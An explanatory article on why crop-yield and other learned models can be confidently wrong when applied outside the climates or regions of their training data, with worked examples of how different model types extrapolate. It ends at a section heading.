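# Extrapolation failures in learned models: why a model trained in one climate or region can be confidently wrong in another

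## What does it mean for a model to predict outside its data?

In statistics and machine learning, extrapolation is prediction for conditions that a model's training data do not cover. Suppose an agronomist fits a maize model to farms in a cool region, where growing-season temperatures average between 14 and 20 °C, and then uses it to predict the yield of a farm where they average 29 °C. The model returns 10.7 tonnes per hectare. This prediction has the same units and number of decimal places as those for the cool farms, and nothing in it shows that the training data included no farm that hot.

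Errors after such a move can be large. Chakravarty (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*, trained neural networks on weather and yields from US counties, one farming region at a time. The network trained in the Northern Crescent, which runs from the Great Lakes to New England, missed the next year's maize yields in its own region by about 24 bushels per acre (1.5 tonnes per hectare). In the Prairie Gateway, the semi-arid plains around Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, the same network missed by about 92 bushels. Part of that error arises because yields there are harder to predict, since a network trained in the Prairie Gateway itself still missed by 43. In this example, the Northern Crescent is the source region, which supplied the training data, and the Prairie Gateway is the target region, where the model is applied.

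### Why there is always an answer

A learned model is a function that takes inputs, such as temperature, rainfall and soil type, and returns an estimate of an outcome, such as crop yield. During training, a computer searches a family of candidate functions, such as straight lines, decision trees or neural networks, for one whose outputs are close to the outcomes in past records.

The cool-region model might be as simple as *yield = 2 + 0.3 × temperature*. Data from farms between 14 and 20 °C determined the 2 and the 0.3, but the formula gives a yield at any temperature, including 10.7 tonnes at 29 °C and 302 at 1,000 °C. Neural networks also give outputs for inputs far outside their training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes the common kind as a patchwork of flat pieces, each covering part of the input space, with the outermost pieces extending without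 end. The paper also stresses that a close fit on the training range does not make the function the right rule, because the fit was measured only on that range.

### Three ways to leave the data

The simplest case is a single input outside its observed range, like the 29 °C farm. Anyone with the training table can check for this by comparing each input with the smallest and largest values in its column. Garibay-Castro, López-Laredo and colleagues (2026), in *Present and Future Climatic Suitability of Castilleja tenuiflora in Mexico*, ran this check on a model of where a Mexican mountain plant could grow in future climates. They marked every map cell where at least one of seven climate inputs fell outside its range in the training area. They also warned that a cell with all seven inputs in range can still have a combination of values that was rare or absent in training.

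A combination of inputs can be new to a model even when each value is within the range of its training data. Suppose the training farms are either cool and wet (16 °C, 900 mm of rain, 8 tonnes per hectare) or hot and dry (30 °C, 300 mm, 3 tonnes), and the new farm is hot and wet (30 °C, 900 mm). Because all the hot training farms were also dry, the effect of heat can't be separated from the effect of drought. A formula based only on temperature and one based only on rain both fit the training data perfectly, but the first predicts 3 tonnes per hectare for the new farm and the second predicts 8. Data from more farms of the same two kinds would not help in choosing between the formulas.

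Then there are conditions that nobody recorded. *Castilleja tenuiflora* draws water and nutrients from the roots of neighbouring plants, and the climate model has no input for those neighbours. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) has a term for the geometric version of this problem: "hyperpolation" is a move in a direction in which the data never varied at all, as when every known point lies on a flat sheet and the new one floats above it. An unrecorded condition may well have varied among the training farms, but the table has no column for it. So a new farm can match old ones on every recorded input and still be a different kind of farm. (The biological conditions that most often go missing are a matter for the next section.)

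Whether a model is predicting outside its data depends on how the new conditions compare with those in its training records, not on geographic distance. Central California and central Chile are about 9,000 km apart, but both have dry summers and mild, wet winters. The summit of Pico de Orizaba, above 5,000 m, is only about 120 km from the tropical port of Veracruz. A model trained in California may therefore have more relevant records for a Chilean vineyard than a model trained in Veracruz has for a potato field up the mountain. The comparison also depends on how the inputs are defined. If one input is "January temperature", central Chile matches nowhere in California, because January is midsummer in Chile.

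### When the inputs shift and when the relation shifts

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of change between the source and target regions. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs *x* differs between the regions, but the distribution of the outcome *y* for any given *x* stays the same. Under concept shift, the distribution of *y* for a given *x* differs.

Covariate shift can occur between two valleys that have the same maize variety, soil and farming practice but different temperatures. Suppose seasons average 14 to 22 °C in the source valley and 18 to 28 °C in the target valley, and a field at 20 °C yields the same in either. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the textbook remedy, which is to weight each training record by how much more common its inputs are in the target than in the source. In this example, weighting makes the fields between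 18 and 22 °C count for more. It doesn't help between 22 and 28 °C, where there are no records to weight, so the model can still be wrong there even though temperature affects yield the same way in both valleys.

Irrigation can cause concept shift. Two counties can have the same temperature and rainfall, but farmers in only one of them pump groundwater. If the table has no irrigation column, identical inputs go with different yields, and a model that is right for one county is wrong for the other. Chakravarty lists unmodelled irrigation among the reasons the Prairie Gateway was the hardest region to predict. Reweighting cannot fix this problem. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), handling concept shift requires further learning, possibly with new labelled examples, which for a crop model are measured yields from the target region.

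Covariate shift and concept shift can be clearly distinguished only where the two regions' inputs overlap. If the source valley never reaches 27 °C, its data are consistent with any yield at that temperature. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that where target inputs fall outside the source data, the usual measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values and cannot be estimated from samples. Their substitute matches target points to source points, mostly nearby ones, and compares the outcomes within each pair. This gives a usable number, but one that mixes a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes with the slope of that relation between the two points. Far from the source data, records alone cannot show which of the two shifts has occurred.

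Real moves usually involve both. Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FLUXtrapolation*, studied models that predict how much carbon vegetation takes up and how much water it loses, with data from 207 measuring towers and 13 inputs. They set three tests: later years at familiar towers, 40 randomly chosen unfamiliar towers, and the 40 hottest towers. The shift in inputs grew in that order. The shift in the relation did not. For water loss it was pronounced in the later years and at the hottest towers, and smaller at the random ones. So a relation can drift at a tower that has not moved, and the authors name soil and understory vegetation among the drivers that the inputs leave out. They could measure this drift only where training and test inputs overlapped, which is Chen and Xia's difficulty in practice. (Fries and colleagues use "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs. The stricter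 sense also requires an unchanged relation.)

### Measuring the error

Two scores recur in this field. For *n* test records with true outcomes *y* and predictions *ŷ*, the root mean squared error is

RMSE = √( Σ(y − ŷ)² / n )

It is the typical size of a miss, in the units of the outcome, with large misses weighing more than small ones. The other score compares the model with a very simple rival, the average outcome *ȳ* of the test records themselves:

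R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect model has an R² of 1, one that does only as well as *ȳ* scores 0, and one that does worse scores below zero. R² has no lower limit on new data, which often confuses people who know it as "the share of variance explained."

*Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (Adjei, 2026) tests predictions of maize yields in five African countries. As a baseline, Adjei predicted every Nigerian yield with the average of the other four countries, about 3,030 kg per hectare. The Nigerian records average 1,256, with a standard deviation of 1,222, so the baseline is too high by roughly 1,780 on average. The mean squared error is the square of this offset plus the square of the standard deviation, which gives an RMSE of √(1,780² + 1,222²), or about 2,160, close to the 2,157 that Adjei reports. R² is then 1 − (2,157 / 1,222)²,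 or −2.12. Without the offset, R² would be zero. Some of the offset may come from how the data were collected, because the Nigerian figures are district statistics, while the other countries have mostly field-level records. Adjei's nine trained models were only slightly better than this kind of baseline. Over all five countries, each predicted from the other four, the models' RMSEs ran from about 1,850 to 1,910 kg per hectare, compared with roughly 1,950 for the baseline, and all nine had an R² below zero.

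Offsets like this are common with crops. *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (2026), a global comparison that includes maize in 8,211 regions, reports that lasting differences between regions account for most of the variability in yields, and year-to-year changes account for less. A model that applies its training region's average yield to another region therefore starts with an error.

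R² also depends on how much yields vary in the test region. The same RMSE of 1,500 kg gives an R² of 0.36 in Rwanda, where Adjei's yields have a standard deviation of 1,874 kg, and −0.51 in Nigeria. A model can also rank every field correctly and still score below zero because all its predictions are too high by the same amount, so a negative R² means the predicted yields are poor but doesn't prove that the model learned nothing.

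### Two kinds of uncertainty

Neighbouring fields with identical entries in the table still differ in yield because of hail, pests, or a tractor that broke down in planting week. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from variation the recorded inputs cannot explain, and more records of the same kind would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the relation between the inputs and yield, which more or better data could reduce. The uncertainty about the hot, wet farm above is almost entirely epistemic. Two formulas fit the records perfectly but differ by 5 tonnes in their predictions for that farm, and a single harvest from one such farm would help greatly in deciding between them.

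Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026), in *ST-LoRA*, a paper on models that read crop images, define the pair in much the same way and note that some researchers dispute whether the split is valid. Irrigation illustrates the problem. If a third of the farms in a region irrigate and nobody records which, the effect of irrigation looks like random scatter, and a model will count it as aleatoric. Adding irrigation to the data removes much of that scatter. If the model is instead moved to a region where every farm irrigates, the same omission pushes all its predictions off in one direction. A margin of error learned from the scatter in the first region reflects that region's mix of farms and may not hold for a different mix.

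### Is nearly every prediction an extrapolation?

Many authors define extrapolation geometrically, using the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. On a flat chart, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the dots. Under this definition, a prediction is interpolation if the new point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) applied this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and concluded that with more than about 100 input variables, practically every new point lies outside the hull.

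Their argument starts from a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the training points unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2) / d of them, which is about 11 trillion for *d* = 100. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, including directions that combine several inputs, and each added input creates many more directions. Real data behave similarly. They reduced standard image collections to 512 numbers per image, in several ways, and found that 81 to 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images when they used 10 of those numbers, but only 0 to 22% did when they used 30. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that such data require extrapolation even when training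 and test points come from the same source.

A crop model that uses daily temperature and rainfall over a 150-day season has 300 inputs. With that many inputs, next year's weather on the same cool farm falls outside the convex hull of the training data, and so does the weather on the farm at 29 °C. The definition counts both as extrapolation, although only the 29 °C farm should worry the agronomist.

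Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied directly in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. The activity in a trained network's last hidden layer, 128 numbers per image, could be compressed to 8 or even 4 numbers with no loss of accuracy, and nearly all test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. The two papers agree about high-dimensional geometry but measure in different spaces. A hull drawn around points on a bent wire misses most of the wire, and Bonnasse-Gahot's compression in effect straightens the wire first. The more useful result came from a 16-number version, in which about half the test images fell inside the hull. In that version, distance to the nearest training image was a good guide to whether the network would get an image right, while being inside or outside the hull was not a reliable one. Both papers used ordinary image collections,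 so neither tested a move to a new climate.

The hull can also include regions with little or no data, as *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on mixtures of pollutants, notes. In the example of the two groups of farms, a mild farm with 23 °C and 600 mm lies exactly halfway between the groups, inside the hull, but no record is anywhere near it. A point outside the hull may be ordinary, and *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) explicitly declines to treat all such points as foreign to the training distribution. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do, and they ask for better definitions.

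A less elegant but more useful test is whether the training data include enough records close to the new case in the conditions that affect the outcome. For maize, these might be heat around flowering, water supply and a few soil properties, but not the rainfall on day 83. By this test, the data usually cover next year on the cool farm, but they don't cover the 29 °C farm. Someone has to judge which conditions matter and how close is close enough. A difference of two degrees may matter little at 18 °C and a great deal near the temperature at which the crop begins to fail. Numerical measures can help decide how close is close enough, but only for conditions that somebody recorded.

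## Why does growth learned in one climate mislead in another?

A crop's growth depends on many things that yield tables leave out, and several of them differ between climates. A model can also get the effect of temperature wrong, even though nearly every table includes temperature.

### Growth rises, peaks and falls with temperature

Warmth speeds up a plant's chemistry, so in a cool region a warmer season usually brings a bigger harvest. *Implications of climate change for agricultural productivity in the early twenty-first century* (2010), a review, explains that photosynthesis and respiration follow curves as temperature rises, while a crop's development, its passage through its life stages, often speeds up in a straight line to a certain level. Growth and development both have an optimum temperature, beyond which more heat slows them. Records from a region that never gets hotter than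 the optimum show only the rising side of the curve. The cool-region formula in the previous section, which adds 0.3 tonnes per hectare for every degree, may describe that side well, but it keeps adding yield past the optimum.

Schlenker and Roberts (2009), in *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields*, estimated where the peak lies for three American crops. They matched county yields from 1950 to 2005, including about 106,000 county-years of maize, with weather data that give the time a crop spent at each one-degree step of temperature. The detail matters because averages can hide heat. A day that swings between 15 and 35 °C has the same midpoint as a day that stays at 25 °C, but only the first exposes the crop to damaging temperatures. Their model has the form

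log(yield) = Σ g(h) × (time spent at temperature h) + controls

where *g(h)* is the effect of spending time at temperature *h*. The controls cover rainfall, technological progress in each state, and lasting differences between counties, such as soil quality. They fitted *g* in three ways (as steps, as a smooth curve and as joined straight lines) and got the same shape each time. Yields rise gently up to 29 °C for maize, 30 °C for soybean and 32 °C for cotton, and then fall more steeply than they rose. Replacing one full day at 29 °C with one at 40 °C lowers the whole year's maize yield by about 7%.

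Ignoring the peak makes a large difference to forecasts. Under Schlenker and Roberts's fastest warming scenario, and if crops keep growing in the same places, their curves predict that yields will fall by 63 to 82% by the end of the century, depending on the crop. A model with a straight-line response to average growing-season temperature predicts changes ranging from a 30% fall to a 6% rise. Nobody can check either forecast yet, and neither includes the possible benefit of extra carbon dioxide. The straight-line model's data included hot counties, which a model from a cool region would lack.

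Even a long record can miss the decline in yield at high temperatures, as US wheat shows. In *Consistent negative response of US crops to high temperatures*, Schauberger, Archontoulis and colleagues (2017) applied the same statistical method to US maize, soybean and wheat. They confirmed that yields of rainfed maize and soybean decline above roughly 30 °C, but found no such decline for wheat. Farmers usually harvest wheat before the worst heat, and its growing season had an average of 6 days' worth of time above 30 °C, compared with about 11 for maize and 13 for soybean. In their crop simulations of the hotter climate of 2071–2099, wheat yields fell at those temperatures too. A model fitted to past US wheat yields could therefore correctly show no heat damage in its own data and still predict yields poorly in a hotter place.

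A crop's optimum temperature also changes as it develops. According to *Needs and opportunities to future-proof crops and the use of crop systems* (2025), soybean grows leaves and stems best at 30 °C, but after flowering its optimum is only 23 °C, and seed growth stops at 39 °C. Rice's optimum similarly drops from 33 °C to 25 °C. A single curve for the whole season blends these stages. This seems to make little difference within the US. When Schlenker and Roberts gave maize a separate curve for July, when it flowers, R² rose only from 0.765 to 0.770. But the blended curve may still fail in a region where the heat comes at a different stage.

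In *Temperature thresholds of extreme heat-induced yield loss in maize and soybean*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used district yields from across the Northern Hemisphere, between 20 and 55° N, to estimate that heat begins to cause substantial losses at 34.8 ± 4.0 °C for maize and 33.7 ± 3.9 °C for soybean. These thresholds are higher than the 2009 figures, probably in part because yields can pass their peak well before losses become substantial. Zhao and colleagues also found that the threshold differs between regions, and genetics, environment and management are among the likely reasons. If so, even a model with the right shape of curve may place the bend at the wrong temperature when it is used in another region.

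### Day length and winter cold

Temperature varies from year to year, but the length of the day on 21 June is the same every year and differs by only about a quarter of an hour across farms in southern Minnesota.

Soybean uses day length to time its flowering, and it flowers sooner when days are short. North American breeders sort varieties into maturity groups, from 000 for the far north to X for the tropics, largely by how they respond to day length and how long they take to ripen. Northern varieties flower even during the long days of a northern summer, which reach about 15½ hours at 45° N. At 10° N the longest day is under 13 hours. A northern variety sown there gets days short enough for rapid flowering almost as soon as it emerges, so it flowers while still small and has few places to set pods.

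A model trained on Minnesota soybeans can learn the effects of temperature, rain and soil, but not the effect of day length, because summer days are nearly the same length everywhere in its training data. If a tropical highland matches Minnesota in temperature, rain and soil, the model will predict a Minnesota harvest there, even though the highland has shorter days during the growing season.

Winter wheat has a similar hidden requirement. It needs several weeks of cold, typically a little above freezing, before it will flower on time (vernalization). On a plain with reliably cold winters, every crop gets enough chilling, so chilling explains none of the difference between good years and bad ones. In a subtropical lowland, the same variety may keep producing leaves and flower late or not at all. The need for chilling can also make warmth appear to have less effect on growth. In the simulations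 that Schauberger and colleagues studied, each extra degree shortened the growing season by about 7.4 days for maize and 5.6 days for soybean, but only 1.3 days for wheat. They point out that warmth delays vernalization, and this delay can offset the faster growth.

Day length and chilling fit a simple formula. Let *x* stand for the recorded inputs and *u* for a condition that the table omits, and write

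yield = f(x, u)

If *u* has the same value *u₀* everywhere in the source region, the records can determine only *f(x, u₀)*, how yield responds to *x* at that value. They don't constrain the response at another value, *u₁*. More farms and more years from the same region don't help, because they all have the same *u₀*. Moving the model to a region with *u₁* therefore causes concept shift.

### When the limiting factor changes

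An input can vary a great deal in the source region and still appear to have no effect. Agronomists have long used a rule of thumb called the law of the minimum, which holds that growth depends on whichever need is least well met. For warmth and water alone, it can be written as

yield = min(yield that warmth allows, yield that water allows)

In a cool, wet valley, warmth might allow 6 tonnes per hectare and water 10, so the farm harvests 6. More rain raises the limit set by water but leaves the harvest unchanged, so a model trained there will correctly find that rain makes no difference. On a hot, dry plain, warmth might allow 12 tonnes but water only 3, so rain matters more than any other variable in the data.

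Real crops switch less abruptly, but American data show the effect. Hunter's (2026) master's thesis, *Irrigated crop yields reveal distinct influences of heat and moisture*, compared irrigated and rainfed yields from the same county and year, across 305 counties mostly on the Great Plains. Rainfall helped predict rainfed yields but had no significant effect on irrigated yields of either maize or soybean. A model trained only on the irrigated fields could therefore learn to ignore rainfall and fail on unirrigated land in the same county.

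### When heat gets the blame for drought

An omitted condition can also rise and fall together with a recorded one. Hot spells are often dry spells, so a table with a column for heat and none for soil water will attribute some of the drought damage to heat. In the notation above, *u* is now a function of *x*, say *u = k(x)*, and the records determine *f(x, k(x))*. The slope that a model learns is then

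∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u) × k′(x)

The first term is the effect of *x* itself. The second is the effect of *u*, multiplied by how fast *u* changes with *x* in the source region. The sum gives good predictions as long as *u* keeps changing with *x* in the same way.

For a small invented example, let *H* be the number of hot days in a season and *D* the water shortfall in millimetres, and let the true rule be

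yield = 10 − 0.05 H − 0.02 D

Suppose every hot day in the source region comes with 10 mm of shortfall, so that *D = 10H*. The yield formula then becomes *yield = 10 − 0.25 H*. A model given only the number of hot days will learn this formula and fit every source farm perfectly, but its estimate of the effect of heat will be five times too large.

| Farm | Hot days | Water shortfall (mm) | True yield (t/ha) | Predicted yield (t/ha) |
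|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, mild year | 4 | 40 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Source, average year | 12 | 120 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Source, hot year | 20 | 200 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Target, hot but irrigated | 20 | 0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Target, cool but dry | 4 | 200 | 5.8 | 9.0 |

The prediction is 4 tonnes too low for the irrigated farm and 3.2 tonnes too high for the cool, dry one. Both farms' hot-day counts appear in the training data, so checking the range of the recorded input would not reveal a problem.

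Hunter's paired counties show the same pattern. Hunter measures heat in degree days above 30 °C, which count how far and for how long the temperature exceeds that threshold. Each extra degree day was associated with a loss of 0.83 bushels per acre for rainfed maize and 0.35 for irrigated maize. For soybean, the loss was 0.19 bushels per acre without irrigation and practically zero with it. Hunter also found that rainfall drops below normal about ten days before hot days and that the soil stays unusually dry for weeks afterwards. *Evidence of sweet corn yield losses from rising temperatures* (Dhaliwal and Williams, 2022) reports a similar contrast in records from 16,040 sweet corn fields, where each degree day above 30 °C at flowering reduced yields by 2% on rainfed fields and 0.5% on irrigated ones.

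Dry soil may also make the air hotter, because evaporation cools the land and a field that has run out of water loses that cooling. Montanari's *Why crop yield decreases at high temperatures* summarises a 2025 experiment by Vargas Zeppetello, Proctor and Huybers, who used a simple model of the land surface and took the water that plants release as a stand-in for yield. The simulation reproduced the familiar rise and fall of yield with temperature, although it included no mechanism by which heat harms growth. Water stress alone can therefore produce such a curve, but the experiment doesn't show that heat is harmless in real fields.

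Schauberger and colleagues reached a similar view from crop simulations. Eight of their nine models left out heat damage to flowering, and none included direct damage to plant tissue. Together the models still matched the observed losses between 30 and 36 °C, and simulated irrigation removed most of those losses. Above about 35 °C, direct damage becomes more likely, and *Needs and opportunities to future-proof crops and the use of crop systems* reports that maize pollen begins to lose viability there. Irrigated maize also kept some sensitivity to heat in Hunter's data. The exact shares of the losses due to direct heat damage and to water shortage remain uncertain, partly because irrigated fields may also have different varieties and more intensive management, as Hunter acknowledges. These shares matter when a model is transferred to a region with a different water supply.

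### Different seeds, farms and pests

Data labelled "maize" cover many varieties, and farmers choose ones that suit their climate. Butler and Huybers (2012), in *Adaptation of US maize to temperature variations*, fitted a separate model to each of more than 1,600 counties in the eastern US, using yields from 1981 to 2008. They measured helpful warmth in degree days above 8 °C and harmful heat in "killing degree days" above 29 °C. An extra killing degree day reduced yields by more than 0.5 bushels per acre in parts of the north-east of their study area, and by less than 0.2 in parts of the south-west. Helpful warmth had its largest effect in the cool north-west and almost none in the hot south-east. In Harvard Gazette's *Corn in a changing climate* (2012), Butler said that northern maize gains more from good days and loses more on bad ones.

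For unirrigated counties, Butler and Huybers summarised the pattern as

loss per extra killing degree day = 0.64 − 0.08 × ln(K)

where *K* is the county's usual number of killing degree days in a season. A cool county with *K* = 50 loses about 0.33 bushels per acre for each extra one, and a hot county with *K* = 400 loses about 0.16. If a summer brings 100 more than usual, a model from the cool county predicts a loss of 33 bushels per acre (about 2 tonnes per hectare), which is twice the loss that the formula gives for the hot county. Individual counties scatter widely around this line, since it explains a little under half of the variation in sensitivity.

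The finding conflicts with an earlier one by Schlenker and Roberts, who split the eastern US into northern, middle and southern states and found much the same temperature curve in each. They took this as a sign that farmers had adapted little to heat. Butler and Huybers report that, on further analysis, the 2009 method also shows regional differences. Field trials give their case some support, since varieties from hot regions tolerated heat better. The relation may also change over time. Schlenker and Roberts found the same threshold before and after 1978, but Raghuram and Coffel (2025) report in a conference abstract, *Drivers of Spatial Variability in Corn Yield Sensitivity to Heat*, that maize in the US Midwest has become more sensitive to extreme heat over the past six decades.

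Farming practices also differ between regions. Schlenker and Roberts left counties west of the 100th meridian out of their main analysis of maize and soybean because farms there often depend on subsidised irrigation. When they analysed the western counties separately, the results for both crops were substantially different. A coarse soil code can also miss differences between soils. Many old tropical soils are acidic and short of available phosphorus, which is much less common in young soils left by glaciers.

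Some pests are absent from a cold source region. The pepper weevil, an insect from Central America, can destroy 33 to 90% of a pepper crop (Xiao, Ling and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling the Historical and Future Potential Global Distribution of the Pepper Weevil*). Adults are unlikely to survive the winter where temperatures stay below −10 °C, so yields from such a region may not reflect any weevil damage. The weevil needs about 256 degree days above 9.6 °C to develop from egg to adult, or roughly 30 days at a steady 18 °C and 14 days at 28 °C, though its development slows again at around 33 °C. A pepper model trained in a cold region might correctly predict that the plants would grow faster in a warmer place, but still overestimate the harvest because the weevils develop faster there too.

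### Moving the same seed

The role of inherited differences is especially hard to see in trees, because a natural forest usually grows from local seed. Trees at cold

 sites are adapted to cold and those at warm sites to warmth, so the climate of the site, *x*, and the tree's inherited make-up, *u*, vary together across the whole map. A model fitted to natural forests therefore learns how each population grows in its home climate, which is little help in predicting how one population would grow somewhere else.

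Foresters separate the two with provenance trials, in which they collect seed from many places and plant the same seed lots at many sites. The differences between lots at one site are then mostly genetic, and the differences between sites for one lot come from the environment. One of the largest such trials began in British Columbia in the 1970s, with lodgepole pine from about 140 origins and some 60 planting sites. Analysts often summarise the results with a transfer function, such as

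growth = a + b d + c d²

where *d* is the climate of the planting site minus the climate of the seed's origin, for instance in degrees of mean annual temperature. When *c* is negative, growth peaks at *d = −b / (2c)* and falls off on either side. The peak need not be at zero. Populations from very cold places often grow best at sites somewhat warmer than home, but a larger move in the same direction can still reduce growth. Short moves may therefore suggest that warmer is better, while longer ones show the opposite.

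Records of where a species lives cannot separate these effects as clearly. *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub* (Pennartz, Tanner and Clayton, 2026) examines whitebrush, which has one population in North America and another in South America. The researchers built a climate model for each population, using 196 northern and 140 southern records, and applied each model to the other continent. The climates that the two populations occupy overlapped little, and the researchers conclude that the populations' needs have probably diverged. But each range also includes climates with no counterpart on the other continent, so some of the mismatch could come from extrapolation. Planting northern and southern seed side by side would test more directly whether the populations' needs differ.

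The same distinction changes forecasts for maize. Butler and Huybers calculated that 2 °C of warming would cut average US county yields by 14% if each county's response to heat stayed as it is. The loss would be 6% if each county's sensitivity instead shifted in line with that of today's hotter counties. The second figure assumes that farmers will switch to suitable varieties and practices as the climate warms. A model fitted across hot and cool counties can include the effect of such switching even if its builders didn't intend it, so it may overestimate yields for a farmer who plants familiar seed in a hotter place.

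### Would more inputs solve the problem?

Adding a missing input to the model often helps, but only if that input varies in the training data. Irrigation records, for example, can help in a region where only some farms irrigate.

Adding day length to the Minnesota table shows why. For simplicity, suppose that every farm has a midsummer day of 15.5 hours and that the model is

yield = a + b × temperature + c × day length

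The data then determine *b* and the sum *a + 15.5c*, but not *a* and *c* separately. Raising *c* by 1 and lowering *a* by 15.5 leaves every prediction in Minnesota unchanged, but it lowers the prediction at a tropical site with 12.5-hour days by 3 tonnes. Training software will still return some value of *c*, often zero, that the harvest records did not determine.

The same problem arises when an input varies only in step with another, as on the hot, dry farms in the previous section. Adding a column for water shortfall would not have fixed the model in the table above, because any pair of effects fits the source farms perfectly as long as the effect of a hot day plus ten times the effect of a millimetre of shortfall equals 0.25. Schlenker and Roberts had this problem with carbon dioxide, which can help plants grow. Its concentration rises smoothly from year to year and is nearly the same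 everywhere, so they could not separate its effect from that of improving farm technology.

A long list of inputs also gives a flexible model more chances to pick up coincidences. Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven method for identifying climate drivers of agricultural yield failure*, warn that machine-learning models of yield are open to this kind of confounding and often predict poorly for regions or years outside their training data. They started with 3,300 daily weather values per season and kept only summaries that helped to predict crop failures in years withheld from training. Testing on withheld years can weed out a relation that held by chance in a few years, but it can't reveal the effect of day length in Minnesota, because day length there follows the same pattern every year. Learning that effect requires harvests from somewhere with different day lengths, or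 an experiment that changes day length with lamps or shades.

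## What do different kinds of model predict beyond their data?

Models that fit the same records almost equally well can give very different answers outside them. A toy crop makes the differences easy to work out. Its true yield, in tonnes per hectare, is

yield = 10 − 0.08 (T − 25)²

where *T* is the season's mean temperature in °C. Yield peaks at 10 tonnes when the season averages 25 °C and falls on either side. (Outside roughly 14 to 36 °C the formula goes negative, so it only makes sense within that span.) The training farms cover 14 to 22 °C evenly, and their records contain no noise. Yields climb from 0.3 tonnes on the coolest farm to 9.3 on the warmest, so every record is on the rising side of the curve. The question is what a farm at 34 °C will harvest. The truth is 10 − 0.08 × 81, or 3.5 tonnes.

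### Five answers for the same farm

The straight line is the simplest model to try. The arithmetic is easier with temperature measured from the middle of the training range, *u = T − 18*, which turns the true rule into

yield = 6.08 + 1.12u − 0.08u²

Because *u* runs evenly from −4 to 4, fitting a straight line keeps the slope of 1.12 and replaces *u²* with its average, 16/3, which gives *yield = 5.65 + 1.12u*. This line explains 98% of the variance among the training farms, with an RMSE of about 0.4 tonnes. At 34 °C, *u* is 16 and the line predicts 5.65 + 17.92 = 23.6 tonnes, more than twice what the crop can yield at any temperature.

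A common kind of neural network also extrapolates in a straight line, but with the slope it learned at the edge of the data. The true curve is already flattening at 22 °C, where its slope is 0.16 × 3 = 0.48 tonnes per degree. At 34 °C, the network predicts 9.28 + 0.48 × 12 = 15.0 tonnes.

For a farm warmer than any in its training data, a decision tree predicts the average yield of its warmest group of training farms. If that group covers 21 to 22 °C, it predicts 9.0 tonnes. A Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between a new case and the recorded ones, can return to the average yield of all the training farms, 5.7 tonnes.

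The last model is a quadratic, *yield = a + bT + cT²*. Any three noise-free records at different temperatures determine its coefficients, and the fitted formula is −40 + 4T − 0.08T². At 34 °C this gives −40 + 136 − 92.5 = 3.5 tonnes, which is exactly right because the true rule is also a quadratic.

| Model | What it does past the warmest farm | Yield at 28 °C | Yield at 34 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
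| Straight line | Keeps its average slope | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| ReLU network | Keeps the slope at the edge | 12.2 | 15.0 |
| Decision tree | Repeats its last value | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Gaussian process (constant mean, short length scale) | Returns to the training average | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Quadratic | Continues the parabola | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| True yield | | 9.3 | 3.5 |

The Gaussian process comes second at 34 °C by luck, because the true yield has by then dropped close to the training average. At 28 °C it is 3.6 tonnes too low, while the tree is nearly right. Among models with the wrong form, the ranking depends on where one asks. (How wide a margin of error each model puts around its answer is a separate matter.)

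### Trees and forests stop at the last split

To grow a regression tree, a computer divides the farms into two groups at some threshold, such as 18 °C, chosen to make the yields within each group as similar as possible. It then divides each group again, and so on. The final groups are the leaves, and each leaf predicts the average yield of its farms.

Suppose the highest threshold in the toy tree is 21 °C. Farms at 22, 34 and 1,000 °C are all above it, so they fall in the same leaf and get the same prediction of 9.0 tonnes. Growing the tree until every leaf holds a single farm raises that prediction only to 9.28, the yield of the warmest farm.

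A random forest grows many decision trees on resampled versions of the training records and averages their predictions. Its predictions therefore always stay within the range of outcomes in the training data, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out. When a forest extrapolates, it predicts a value close to those of the nearest training samples, according to *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020).

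A random forest's predictions can become constant well before the edge of its training data. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) describes a forest that predicts a planet's radius from properties of the planet and its star. When the researchers lowered the star's temperature for one planet and kept every other input fixed, the predicted radius stayed the same at all temperatures below 4,500 K, although the training data included stars as cool as 2,560 K.

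Boosted trees, such as those in the widely used program XGBoost, add up many small corrections instead of averaging. Each correction is constant past its last threshold, so the total is too. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that neither forests nor boosted trees can output a value above the largest training outcome. This is true of forests, but boosted trees can exceed that maximum when inputs occur in a new combination. For example, if the training plots yield 2 tonnes untreated, 5 with fertiliser alone and 5 with irrigation alone, boosted trees with one split each learn to add 3 tonnes for either treatment, so they predict 8 for a plot with both.

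The ceiling matters for crops because yields can exceed it even in the region where the model was trained. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* reports that forests did not beat ordinary linear regression at forecasting the coming year's maize yields in Iowa from previous years. US maize yields have risen for decades, so a ceiling at the past record was probably part of the reason. In the toy crop, though, the ceiling helps by keeping the tree's error at 34 °C to about a quarter of the straight line's.

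### ReLU networks run straight on

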